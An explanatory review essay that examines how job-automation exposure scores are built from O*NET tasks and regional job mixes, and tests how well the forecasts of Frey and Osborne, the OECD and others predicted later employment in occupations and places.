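# How well regional forecasts of job automation have predicted employment, and what they missed

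## What does an exposure forecast measure, and how does it become a number for a region?

Forecasts of job automation estimate which kinds of work machines could do. Each occupation, such as cashier or surgeon, gets a score that is usually the same across the country. Researchers then average the scores over the jobs in each city or region to compare how much of that work each place has. The modern series of forecasts began in 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne circulated an Oxford working paper that put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of automation. Most maps of places threatened by robots, or more recently by AI, show these regional averages. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published such averages for US states, cities and counties in 2019.

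Newspapers have tended to treat the numbers as predictions of job losses. *Robots, Automation, and Employment* (Wolters 2020), a survey of the field written at MIT, collects some of the headlines, including one that said robots would take as many as 800 million jobs within 13 years. The report behind that headline, from the consultancy McKinsey, gave a range of 10 million to 800 million. The range was that wide because McKinsey's analysts had to guess what would happen at several stages between a machine working and a job disappearing.

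### Exposure, adoption and employment

Exposure is the degree to which a technology could do, or help with, the tasks in a job. Adoption is the actual use of the technology by firms or workers. Employment change is how much the number of people in those jobs rises or falls over time. An occupation score measures only exposure. Older papers often call this score "automation risk", meaning an estimated probability that the occupation could be automated, and the word "risk" makes it easy to confuse exposure with employment change.

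Exposure leads to adoption only when a machine that can do a task in a laboratory becomes a product, the product costs less than the worker, and firms buy it. According to Wolters, McKinsey's analysts recorded how long 100 earlier automation products had taken to go from first research to launch. They assumed that the price of each new product would fall every year (by 16 percent for hardware and 5.3 percent for software) until it undercut the wage for the same activity. They estimated how quickly firms would buy it from the spread of products such as airbags, colour televisions and dishwashers. On average, they expected a product to reach 50 percent adoption 5 to 16 years after it became cheaper than labour. Actual use can fall far short of what is possible. *Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, the Brookings study by Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019), cites a McKinsey estimate that the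 United States had achieved only 18 percent of its "digital potential".

Adoption also doesn't determine what happens to employment. If machines take over 40 percent of the working time in an occupation, each unit of output needs only 60 percent of the labour it did before. Employment then falls by 40 percent if output stays the same. If lower prices lead customers to buy two-thirds more, employment returns to where it started, since 0.6 × 1.67 is about 1, and any further growth in sales adds jobs. Economists call the loss the displacement effect and the offsetting gain the productivity effect. The standard example of the gain exceeding the loss is weaving in the 1800s. Muro and colleagues retell the economist James Bessen's finding that mechanised looms made cloth so much cheaper, and households bought so much more of it, that textile employment rose.

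The spread of exposure across a job's tasks matters too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm's demand for an occupation with two variables, the average exposure of its tasks and the concentration of that exposure in a few of them. If AI could do half of every task in one occupation and all of half the tasks in another, the two would have the same average exposure, but workers in the second could shift their effort to the unexposed tasks.

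Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs* that exposure measures are not linked to wages, prices, profits or the cost of investment, and do not estimate the likelihood of adoption. Researchers have not agreed on whether a high score means that the occupation may vanish, that its content may change, or that its workers may need retraining for the same job. A score of 0.8 is compatible with any of these outcomes, and with growth in the occupation.

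### From tasks to an occupation score

Most exposure forecasts start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks and skills of each occupation. The current release, 31.0, contains 18,838 task statements. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review written for the programme that runs the database, examined 19 studies of AI's impact on work in detail and found that 16 of them used O\*NET.

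Most researchers first rate each task, then average the ratings. The raters may be AI specialists, crowd workers or a language model. Other researchers skip the judgment and count how often a task's wording turns up in patents, or how often people bring the task to a chatbot. (That last approach gives observed usage, which sits closer to adoption than to capability.) The average usually gives more weight to the tasks that matter most in the job:

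occupation score = sum of (task weight × task rating) ÷ sum of task weights

In the widely copied scheme of Eloundou and colleagues (2024), a task is exposed if a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half. Some tasks meet that test with the model alone, and others only if someone builds extra software around it. Core tasks count double. A hypothetical occupation might have three core tasks (one directly exposed, one exposed only with extra software and one unexposed) and two supplemental tasks (one directly exposed and one unexposed), for a total weight of 8. Its score is 3/8, or 0.375, if only direct exposure counts. The score is 4/8, or 0.5, if tasks that need extra software count for half, and 5/8, or 0.625, if they count in full. Eloundou and colleagues publish all three versions, and for this occupation the highest score is two-thirds above the lowest.

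The weight given to software-dependent tasks can also change which of two indices shows more exposure. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares the calibrated version of its open exposure index with a benchmark. Averaged over US employment, the new index is higher than the benchmark when only direct exposure counts, but lower once software-dependent tasks get a weight of a quarter or more.

Putka and colleagues list further weaknesses. Averaging ratings across a job's tasks ignores how the tasks depend on one another, so the average may misrepresent the job as a whole. People who know a job well seldom know what AI can do, and people who know AI seldom know the job, so averaging their ratings evens out individual quirks but not the gaps in knowledge they share. Usage records cover only the ways people use a few chat products. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues raise a more basic concern: the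 rated tasks belong to today's work process, which an important technology tends to rearrange, and a rating for a step that has disappeared would reveal little about the worker who used to perform it.

### From occupations to a place

The regional figure needs one more average.

regional exposure = sum over occupations of (share of local employment × occupation score)

Two invented towns with three kinds of job show how it behaves. All the numbers in the table are made up.

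| | Production | Service | Professional | Regional exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, share of jobs | 40% | 40% | 20% | |
| Town B, share of jobs | 10% | 40% | 50% | |
| Older-style scores | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | A 0.54, B 0.33 |
| Generative-AI-style scores | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | A 0.28, B 0.43 |

With the older scores, town A gets 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54, and town B gets 0.33. With scores like those researchers now produce for generative AI (systems that write text, code and images), A falls to 0.28 and B rises to 0.43. The ranking reverses even though each town's mix of jobs is unchanged.

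Service jobs make up 40 percent of employment in both towns, so the service score doesn't affect the comparison. The towns' shares of production and professional jobs each differ by 30 percentage points, and the difference in their exposure is those 30 points multiplied by the difference between the production and professional scores. The ranking therefore depends on which of those two scores is larger.

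Published indices also differ in whether they rate low-wage or high-wage work as more exposed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues correlated several of them with the median wages of US occupations. Frey and Osborne's score has a correlation of −0.56 with wages, so it tends to be higher for low-paid occupations. The score of Eloundou and colleagues has a correlation of +0.42. A map based on Frey and Osborne's score will tend to mark low-wage places as exposed, and one based on the Eloundou score will tend to mark high-wage places, even if both use the same employment data.

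Some publications report the share of jobs above a cut-off instead of the average, which gives different results. With a cut-off of 0.7, town A has 40 percent of its jobs at high risk on the older scores and town B has 10 percent. On the newer scores, neither town has any. Muro and colleagues used a cut-off of 70 percent, which they call mostly arbitrary. Their own statistical tests pointed to a cut-off between 75 and 85 percent.

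The formula relies heavily on the assumption that a given occupation is equally exposed everywhere. A machinist in a plant full of old equipment gets the same score as one in a plant with new equipment, and a bookkeeper in a bank's head office gets the same score as one at a garage. Muro and colleagues note that because their occupation scores are national, the differences they find between regions "depend purely" on the local mix of industries and occupations. They add that some regions will surely adopt the technology faster or use it better than others. In the example with the older scores, it would take a large error to make towns A and B equal, since the true score for A's production workers would have to be 0.275 instead of 0.8. But towns in real rankings often sit a point or two apart, and a small error would be enough to close that gap.

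The assumption that an occupation involves the same work everywhere is harder to believe across countries, since an IT developer in India may do rather different work from one in the United States. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) still applies the same formula to national workforces. It has exposure scores for 427 occupations but employment figures for only 40 broad groups, so it takes a simple mean of the scores within each group. A rare occupation therefore counts as much as a common one in the same group.

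### The data and their limits

O\*NET supplies the task descriptions, which its staff gather from people who hold the jobs and from occupational experts. They update the database in batches. Release 31.0 updated 208 of its 1,016 occupations, so a researcher who scores all of them is using descriptions of different ages. The database contains no local information and does not count workers.

Researchers of US regions take the job counts from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), an employer survey run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). It has estimates for about 830 occupations in about 530 metropolitan and nonmetropolitan areas, far more detail than any other regular source. It leaves out the self-employed, household workers and most of farming. BLS withholds some local figures to protect employers' confidentiality or because the estimates are too unreliable, which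 leaves gaps in the small places where exposure tends to differ most from the average.

OEWS is a good source for the shares in the formula but a much worse one for checking, some years later, what happened. BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency "does not encourage the use of OEWS data for time-series analysis". Each year's estimate pools six half-yearly rounds of the survey, spread over three years. If firms suddenly cut an occupation in the summer of 2022, and the six rounds counted equally, about a third of the cut would show in the estimates for May 2023, two-thirds a year later and all of it only in May 2025. To bring the older rounds up to date, BLS assumes that each industry's mix of occupations changes slowly. That assumption is sensible for most purposes, but it hides some of the effect of a technology that changes the mix quickly.

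The BLS data are also not fully comparable over time. BLS moved to new occupation codes between 2019 and 2021, and some occupations, such as data scientists, have no separate figures from before the change. In 2021 it adopted a new method that estimates figures for establishments it did not observe from a handful of similar ones. In 2024 it adopted new metropolitan boundaries, so an area's job count can rise because a county was added to it.

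Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building their own consistent series. To study 1980 to 2016, Muro and colleagues used census records, 330 occupations with fixed definitions and 722 commuting zones. A commuting zone is a group of counties within which most people both live and work, and its boundaries can stay fixed when official city limits change. The 330 occupations are broader categories than the roughly 800 used in their forecasts.

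The third source is the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. Because it interviews households, it covers age, sex, race, education and whether someone is out of work, which an employer survey cannot. It can also follow the same people for a while. Putka and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Fossen and Sorgner attached three occupation scores to individuals in the CPS and tracked their job changes and wage growth. The CPS sample is far too small to give detailed occupations for a single town, so the survey is mostly useful for national tests.

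### How to judge a record

The simplest check of a forecast groups occupations or places by their risk score at the start of the period and compares employment growth across the groups. Its main merit is that the result is easy to understand. The result depends on where the groups are divided and on whether each occupation counts equally or in proportion to its jobs. If occupations are weighted by jobs, a few large ones, such as cashiers, can largely determine a group's result.

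Rank correlation doesn't need the cuts. It ranks places by predicted risk and again by how badly employment did, then compares the two orders. For n places the usual formula is 1 − 6D ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. It gives 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If a forecast ranks five towns 1 to 5 for risk, and their actual ranks for job loss are 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, then D is 4 and the correlation is 0.8, which is high. It would be just as high if all five towns had gained jobs and the same ranks ran from the smallest gain to the largest. A high rank correlation can therefore support a claim about which places did worse than others, but not about how many jobs the country lost.

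The hardest test of an exposure score is whether it improves on a simple forecast that past trends continue. Suppose production jobs in town A fell by 2 percent a year in the decade before anyone published a score, and by 2 percent a year in the decade after. A map that marked town A as high risk would look correct, but so would a forecast that extended the earlier trend. To measure what the score adds, a researcher predicts growth from past growth alone, predicts it again from past growth plus exposure, and compares the errors on places or years not used to fit either equation. If the average error is 2.0 percentage points with the trend alone and 1.8 with exposure added, the score has cut the error by a tenth. If the errors are equal, the score may still describe the world correctly, but it doesn't improve the forecast of a planner who already had the trend.

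Muro and colleagues also repeat McKinsey's timetable, in which adoption picks up around 2045 and is complete no earlier than 2065, so employment in 2026 can't show whether that prediction is right. The three checks can establish only whether places and occupations with high scores have done worse so far. News headlines presented the scores as predicting this, but Muro and colleagues claimed less. They described their figures as "what is possible—not what is likely", and probably an upper bound.

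## Did the occupations rated most at risk lose jobs?

Up to 2019, occupations with high automation risk scores kept adding jobs in most of the data, though more slowly than other occupations. Between 2019 and 2024, employment in a small American sample of these occupations fell on average. Economists disagree about how well the scores predicted these changes, partly because nearly all of the scores they tested are based on the judgments of one group of researchers in Oxford.

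### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label the 70 occupations they felt most sure about. They read the O\*NET description of each one and gave it a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment, with all the data it might need, could do every task in the job, and a 0 if not. Coelli and Borland (2019), in their critique *Behind the headline number*, count 37 ones among the 70. Cashiers, fast-food cooks, taxi drivers, loan officers and accountants got a 1, while surgeons, clergy, plumbers, waiters and economists got a 0.

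The next step was to find measurable traits that separate the two groups. Frey and Osborne argued that three "engineering bottlenecks" would hold machines back for the next decade or two. They called the first one perception and manipulation, meaning the handling of irregular objects in cluttered places. The other two were creative intelligence and social intelligence. They chose nine O\*NET ratings to stand for the three:

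- finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces, for perception and manipulation
- originality and knowledge of the fine arts, for creative intelligence
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others, for social intelligence

A statistical program then learned from the 70 examples how the nine ratings relate to the labels. For any occupation it computes a hidden value, f, which is higher the more the occupation's ratings resemble those of the occupations labelled 1. It turns f into a probability:

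probability of computerisation = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of 2 gives 0.88 and an f of −2 gives 0.12. The program, a Gaussian process classifier, doesn't require f to rise or fall in a straight line with each rating, so a rating can matter a lot in some jobs and hardly at all in others. Frey and Osborne ran it on all 702 occupations for which they had data. They included the original 70 because they regarded their own labels as imperfect, and they used the program's results in place of those labels. For instance, the experts had labelled housekeeping cleaners as safe, but the program's probability for them was 0.69.

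Frey and Osborne tested the program by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, a hundred times with different random halves. They scored it by the chance that an occupation labelled 1 gets a higher probability than an occupation labelled 0. It scored 0.894, compared with 0.827 for a simpler linear model and 0.5 for guessing. They concluded that their subjective judgments were systematically related to the O\*NET ratings. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the judgments were right, because a panel that consistently overrated computers would produce just as clear a pattern.

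Finally, they sorted occupations into high risk (0.7 and above), medium risk, and low risk (below 0.3), and added up the 2010 jobs in each group. The high-risk group held 47 percent of US employment, about 65 million of the 138 million jobs they covered. The medium group held 19 percent and the low group 33 percent.

The 47 percent estimate depends heavily on the cut-off. When Coelli and Borland repeated the calculation, they got 64 percent at a cut-off of 0.5, 48 percent at 0.7 and 31 percent at 0.9. They criticised the labels more strongly. O\*NET lists 17 tasks for accountants and auditors, including interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to management. It is hard to see how a panel that had read the list could have called all of them automatable. The assumption of unlimited data also left out the work of gathering information. Twelve of the 13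 professional and technical occupations that the panel labelled automatable have an average or above-average rating for "getting information".

The scores also contradict the theory behind them. If dexterity is a bottleneck to automation, occupations that need a lot of it should have low probabilities, but Coelli and Borland found that all three perception and manipulation ratings rise with the predicted probability. In Frey and Osborne's own data, manual dexterity averages 36 in the high-risk group and 22 in the low-risk group. Wolters notes that the classifier gave airline pilots 18 percent and industrial truck operators 93 percent, although pilots of a typical Airbus fly by hand for only a few minutes per flight.

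### What the 47 percent claims

Frey and Osborne's claim was about technical feasibility, and its timing was loose. They wrote that the high-risk occupations were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They set aside wages, the price of equipment, regulation, public resistance, and the possibility that a machine would free workers for other tasks.

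Other passages give more support to people who read the study as a forecast. Frey and Osborne suggested treating the probabilities as a "rough timeline", with the high-probability occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They expected this first wave to include most transport and logistics workers, most office support staff, and production workers. By the time they published the study in a journal four years later, again as *The future of employment* (2017), people were widely quoting the 47 percent figure without its qualifications.

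Even critics of the study repeated the stronger version of its finding. In *Oops*, a short 2022 article meant to debunk the study, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, described the finding as "47 percent of jobs will be destroyed". Later estimates got similar treatment. In 2018 a trade publication reported a much lower figure under the headline *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs*, although the article quoted Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's employment director, calling the estimates subject to "considerable uncertainty". In October 2019 a debate moderator told twelve Democratic presidential candidates that automation could eliminate about a quarter of American jobs within ten years, and six of them discussed the subject.

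### Why other researchers got 9 and 14 percent

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, commissioned the best-known reply to Frey and Osborne, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). In it, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that machines take over tasks, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given every bookkeeper a score of 98 percent, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 percent of bookkeeping clerks can do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne had scored at 92 percent, the figure is 4 percent.

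Arntz and colleagues therefore estimated the risk for individual workers instead of whole occupations. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks workers what they do on the job. They assigned the Frey and Osborne probabilities to the American respondents and estimated how the probability of automation varies with a person's tasks, education, pay, industry and other characteristics. They then used the resulting equation to predict the probability for each worker in the United States and 20 other countries. Only 9 percent of American workers had a predicted probability above 70 percent. The average over the 21 countries was also 9 percent, with a range from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

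*Revisiting the risk of automation* (2017), a follow-up by the same team, isolated the effect of differences in tasks among workers in the same occupation. Accounting for these differences, with everything else held constant, lowered the estimated share of American jobs at high risk from 38 to 9 percent. The remaining gap between 38 percent and Frey and Osborne's 47 percent must come from differences in the data.

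Coelli and Borland doubt this explanation. They think the figure is low mainly because the survey sorts workers into only 39 broad occupation groups. Suppose one group contains two occupations of equal size, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35. If each keeps its own score, half of the workers are above the 0.7 line. If the survey answers don't distinguish the two occupations, the equation predicts about 0.65 for everyone, and nobody is above the line. The average risk is the same, but the share at "high risk" falls from 50 percent to zero. Arntz and colleagues' own chart shows this kind of shift, with scores that had clustered near 0 and 1 moving into the middle. The main open question about the 9 percent is how much of the shift reflects real variety in people's work and how much comes from coarse data.

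Nedelkoska and Quintini's 2018 OECD paper, *Automation, skills use and training*, tried to avoid the problem by using more detailed occupational categories and survey questions closer to the three bottlenecks. They also worked with data on individuals, using 4,656 observations of job skills compared with Frey and Osborne's 70, according to the technology news site GeekWire. They estimated that 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries had a probability of being automated above 70 percent. IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) put this at more than 66 million workers. The estimate for the United States was 10 percent, as Raphaela Hyee notes in a later OECD publication.

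The estimates of 47, 9 and 14 percent are not independent. As Wolters points out, the later researchers also relied on the original labelling of 70 occupations. They changed how they extended the labels to other workers but did not reassess the original judgments, such as whether a computer could replace an accountant. Employment data can't show which of the three estimates is right, but they can show whether jobs with high scores did worse than jobs with low ones.

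### Employment after the forecasts

The broadest test covers 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (OECD, 2021) summarises a study by OECD economists Georgieff and Milanez. They used the scores behind the 14 percent estimate, not Frey and Osborne's, and ranked 38 broad occupations by their share of jobs at high risk. Employment grew by an average of 6 percent in the riskier half and 18 percent in the safer half.

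Only six of the 38 occupations shrank. The OECD says all six were at high risk to begin with, but in its own chart one of them, sales workers, is just below the average risk. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk score, with half of their jobs above the line, yet they grew faster than every other occupation except computing professionals. Assemblers, with the third-highest score, also grew faster than average. The 6 and 18 percent are simple averages, which count a small occupation as much as a large one. On that basis, total employment across the 21 countries grew by 12 percent, but it grew by only 8.4 percent when Georgieff and Milanez weighted occupations by size.

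The risk scores distinguished slow-growing from fast-growing occupations, but they did not do the same for countries. The share of jobs at high risk ranged from 6.5 percent in Norway to 34.6 percent in Slovakia, and employment did not grow more slowly in countries with larger shares, even after Georgieff and Milanez allowed for the depth of the 2008 crisis, national wealth, taxes and labour market rules. On its website, the OECD goes further and reports that employment grew faster in the countries that faced higher risk. It suggests that automation may have raised productivity and, through it, demand.

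Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities on US data for 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018, weighted by the size of each occupation. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in all the others. The gap of 3.5 points has a standard error of 2.4, so it could plausibly be zero. The evidence is stronger when they use the full range of probabilities instead of two groups. Expected growth is then 6.6 points lower for an occupation with a probability of 1 than for one with a probability of 0. If there were no link, the chance of seeing one that strong would be well under 1 percent.

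The ITIF article reports a correlation of 0.26 between risk and job loss for 2013 to 2021, so risk accounts for about 7 percent of the differences in job loss between occupations. Employment of insurance underwriters, who were among those rated most at risk, grew 16.4 percent, while employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest risk rating, fell 8.9 percent.

The experts' labels predicted employment less well in Ireland. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, chose the country because it had gone further in adopting digital technology than most EU members. Cedefop's *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation* (2020) used the Irish labour force survey to follow the occupations that the Oxford panel had called fully automatable from 2013 to 2018. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 2 percent, but almost 40 percent of them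 grew. (The back-cover summary misstates this as an "almost 40% increase".) They were more likely than the non-automatable occupations to grow slowly or shrink. But a 2 percent fall is very small for occupations rated fully automatable, even if only a quarter to a half of the forecast period had passed.

### Did the scores improve on what economists already knew?

Long before 2013, labour economists were sorting occupations by whether the work is mostly mental or manual, and whether it is routine, meaning that it follows rules a programmer could write down. They expected computers to replace routine work. Frey and Osborne thought this framework inadequate because machine learning was spreading into non-routine work such as driving and legal writing. They predicted that computers would now mainly replace low-wage jobs, rather than the middle-wage jobs that earlier computerisation had reduced.

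Coelli and Borland put the two approaches into the same equation. The table shows the share of the differences in growth between occupations that each version explains.

| What the equation includes | Share of differences explained, 2013–18 |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probability alone | 2.4% |
| Routine and manual categories alone | 8.2% |
| Both | 8.4% |

When the older categories are included in the equation, the effect of Frey and Osborne's probability shrinks from −6.6 points to −2.7 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Over the longer period from 2010 to 2018, it turns slightly positive. A second test, using a continuous index of how routine each occupation is, gives the same result.

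Frey and Osborne's forecast and the older classification of jobs by how routine they are largely agree about which jobs are in trouble. Some 81 percent of employment in routine mental work, which is mostly clerical and sales jobs, falls in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group. Employment in routine mental work grew only about 1 percent over the five years, against 11 or 12 percent for each of the other three categories. The two approaches disagree about non-routine manual work, such as cleaning, food service and personal care. Frey and Osborne rated about half of that employment as high risk, but the category grew as fast as professional and managerial work. The number of personal care aides, whom they also rated as high risk, nearly doubled from 1.14 million to more than 2 million. By 2018, the forecast had held up for the routine jobs that economists already expected to do badly, but not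 for the non-routine manual jobs it added.

Coelli and Borland split occupations into thirds by how much perception and manipulation they need, and found partial support for Frey and Osborne's theory of bottlenecks. The third that needs least grew 6.3 points more slowly than the middle third, as the theory implies, but the third that needs most did no better than the middle. Frey and Osborne's own scores point the opposite way from their theory, and Coelli and Borland suspect the hand labels are the cause.

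None of this tests the scores against the occupations' own past growth. Michael Handel came closer in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. He took occupations that well-known writings on automation had named as vulnerable and compared their growth in 1999–2009 with their growth in 2008–18 and with the agency's projections to 2029. If AI had begun to speed up job loss, growth should have been weaker in the later decade. He found little evidence that job loss had generally accelerated or departed from earlier trends.

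Handel's design has limits. He studied occupations that other writers had used as examples, not a complete list ranked by score. His figures for the two decades come from two data series with slightly different coverage. The third period is a forecast, and Frey and Osborne had complained that the agency's projections lag behind technology. Handel warns that counts of jobs at risk can be too high. Some estimates put three million drivers at risk from self-driving trucks, but only 1.7 million people drive heavy trucks, and not all of them work the long motorway routes that suit the technology best.

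In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used reports of how automated jobs already were instead of predictions of automation. Hanson describes the main data in *Automation*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, as 1,505 expert reports on 832 US job types between 1999 and 2019. Scholl and Hanson found that increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment. The job features that best predicted how automated a job was also stayed the same over those 20 years, and they seemed to be features that suit ordinary machinery. These results don't directly test Frey and Osborne's probabilities, but if even reported automation didn't predict job losses, a guess about future automation probably would not.

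### The Chicago Fed's count, 2019 to 2024

The most recent check is *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in July. It compared employment in 2019 and 2024 for occupations with two kinds of score. One was Frey and Osborne's probability, and the other was an "AI applicability" score that Tomlinson and colleagues had built from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2024. The second score measures how successfully Copilot helps with an occupation's work activities and how much of the work those activities cover.

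Employment fell by 3 percent on average in the occupations that Frey and Osborne's scores put at high risk and by 6 percent in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in the low-risk ones. Total employment in the occupations most exposed by the Copilot scores rose by 4.05 percent, from about 8.3 million to 8.6 million. Employment in the least exposed occupations fell by about 1.3 percent, from 3.97 million to 3.91 million.

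These numbers come from a small sample that can't represent high-risk occupations in general. Tomlinson and colleagues listed the 40 occupations with the highest Copilot scores and the 40 with the lowest, and Broady and colleagues used the 70 of those 80 that they could match to Frey and Osborne's list. The sample therefore leaves out about 630 of Frey and Osborne's occupations, including all those in the middle of the Copilot ranking. It includes dredge operators, tyre builders and telemarketers, but not most of the office and transport jobs in which Frey and Osborne expected the first wave of automation.

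The averages by risk group are also unweighted, so each occupation counts equally, whatever its size. The changes listed in the paper's tables for the 36 high-risk occupations average −2.5 percent, which matches the published −3 apart from rounding. One of the 36 is fashion models, a tiny occupation that grew by 131 percent. Without that occupation, the average is −6.3 percent.

| Risk group | Occupations | Mean change | Mean without the largest gainer | Median change | Number that shrank |
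|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −2.5% | −6.3% | −3.5% | 21 |
| Moderate | 18 | −6.4% | −8.5% | −7.5% | 11 |
| Low | 16 | +8.1% | +4.9% | +0.5% | 8 |

Excluding a single occupation, models, makes the high-risk group's result as bad as the published figure for the moderate group. When all three groups are treated alike, the moderate group does worst. The median, the change for the middle occupation in each group, is less sensitive to outliers, and by that measure the low-risk group leads the high-risk group by only four points. Half of the low-risk occupations lost jobs. Broady and colleagues report that pay rose by 26 percent in the high-risk group, more than in the other two, but without models, whose pay rose by 124 percent, the increase is 23 percent, close to the low-risk group's 22 percent.

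The Copilot comparison measures the change in total employment, so large occupations dominate it. Its +4 percent therefore isn't directly comparable with the −3 percent. The growth also reversed slightly in 2024, when employment in the most exposed occupations fell from its 2023 peak of 8.66 million to 8.62 million, while employment in the least exposed occupations rose by 2.4 percent.

Both comparisons start just before the pandemic, which cut employment in the least exposed occupations by 9.5 percent in a single year. Both also use OEWS data, which are pooled over three years, so about half of the information behind the 2024 figures predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Broady and colleagues don't claim that AI or automation caused any of the changes. They conclude that exposure scores are better at indicating which occupations will be reorganised than at forecasting decline. Their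 data do support the part about forecasting decline, since the high-risk group includes the occupations with both the largest fall in the sample (telemarketers, −51 percent) and the largest gain (models).

### An earlier forecast, for offshoring

Frey and Osborne modelled their method on studies of offshoring. In 2009 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs could be moved abroad, or could be within a decade or two. He reasoned that a job has to stay if the worker must be at a particular place or deal with people face to face. He read the O\*NET description of each occupation and gave it a two-digit score, which he admitted was subjective. Others computed rankings from O\*NET variables, but Blinder found that these rankings put lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move abroad, and data entry keyers and telephone operators among the hardest. Frey and Osborne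 tried to combine the two approaches by labelling a few occupations by hand and using a formula for the rest.

Blinder's forecast and Frey and Osborne's both estimate the share of jobs to which something could happen within ten or twenty years, which makes both hard to check. A job that could move abroad but never does still counts as offshorable, so Blinder's percentage can't be wrong in the way that a forecast of job losses can. A fall in employment doesn't show whether either forecast was right. In the Chicago Fed's sample, employment of telephone operators fell by 17 percent between 2019 and 2024, and that of switchboard operators by 47 percent. Blinder thought it absurd to call telephone operators immovable, and Frey and Osborne gave them a 97 percent chance of computerisation. Employment counts don't show how much of the fall came from offshoring and how much from automation, which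 would take records of where the calls went.

### Order, size and timing

Frey and Osborne's scores and the OECD's have some merit as rankings. High-risk occupations did worse than low-risk ones in the US data for 2013–18, in the OECD's 21 countries and in the Chicago Fed's sample. But the relationship is weak and uneven in the middle of the scale, and in the one direct comparison, simply sorting jobs into routine and non-routine did more than three times as well. The scores are most reliable for clerical work and least reliable for low-paid jobs that involve physical work or care, where employment of personal care aides and food preparation assistants moved in the opposite direction from what their scores suggested.

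The number of high-risk jobs had grown by about 7 percent by 2018. If the 47 percent is read as a forecast that machines would eliminate all of those jobs at a steady pace over 20 years, a quarter of them should have been gone by then. That is a very wide miss, even if the losses were to start slowly. Frey and Osborne never forecast a number of losses, though, so a planner can't use the 47 percent to estimate how many people will need new work. The same is true of the 9 and 14 percent estimates.

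The employment record is still too incomplete to judge the timing of Frey and Osborne's forecast, because their "decade or two" from 2013 ends between 2023 and 2033, and all but one of the checks stop before 2023. But they were wrong about the order in which the technology would arrive. They thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative or social work in that period, and gave writers a 3.8 percent chance of computerisation and editors 5.5 percent. They used making a subtle joke as an example of something hard for a computer, but Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's jokes as equal to or funnier than those written by humans. Of the 16 occupations in Broady and colleagues' sample that Frey and Osborne had rated safest, 12 are on the list of those for which Copilot is most useful. Employment in those 12 grew by about 2 percent on average between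 2019 and 2024, compared with 27 percent in the other four (ship's engineers, oral surgeons, prosthodontists and fire service supervisors).

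## Did the places rated most at risk lose jobs?

Before generative AI, forecasters broadly agreed that automation most threatened small towns, factory regions and places with few graduates. Employment records support these rankings less than that agreement suggests. In American places that had many routine jobs in 1980, less-educated workers later moved into low-paid service jobs more than they did elsewhere, which changed the kinds of jobs people had without necessarily reducing the number. Most of the regions the OECD studied gained jobs between 2011 and 2016, including all four in Slovakia, one of which was among those rated most at risk.

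### Where the forecasts put the risk

Frank, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Small cities face greater impact from automation*, averaged Frey and Osborne's probabilities over the 2014 job mix of 380 US metropolitan areas. In every city, between half and three-quarters of employment was exposed to automation. A city ten times as large as another had, on average, 3.2 percentage points less exposure, and population explained 28 percent of the differences between cities. Small cities were still more exposed under the more cautious scores of Arntz and colleagues, but the gap shrank to 1.2 points and population explained about 7 percent of the differences.

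The pattern comes from the kinds of jobs that big cities attract. Frank and colleagues sorted occupations into five clusters by skill and measured how employment in each grows with population. Specialised technical jobs, such as chemist and mathematician, have an exponent of 1.39, so a city ten times as large has about 25 times as many of them (10 to the power 1.39). Entertainment and service jobs have an exponent of 0.94, so the larger city has only about 9 times as many. Cashiers widen the gap more than any other occupation, because they have a high score and small cities employ proportionally more of them. Small cities also employ proportionally more elementary school teachers, which narrows the gap because teachers have a low score.

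Frank and colleagues call a city "resilient" if its average exposure score is low, regardless of how it coped with automation. Their best statistical model uses skills, education, output per head and population to explain 66 percent of the differences in exposure between cities, but it does not predict later employment. They define "impact" more carefully, as the size of the change in skills that a city has to absorb. They treat it as an upper bound on job losses because employment can also grow, as it did among bank tellers after cash machines made branches cheaper to open.

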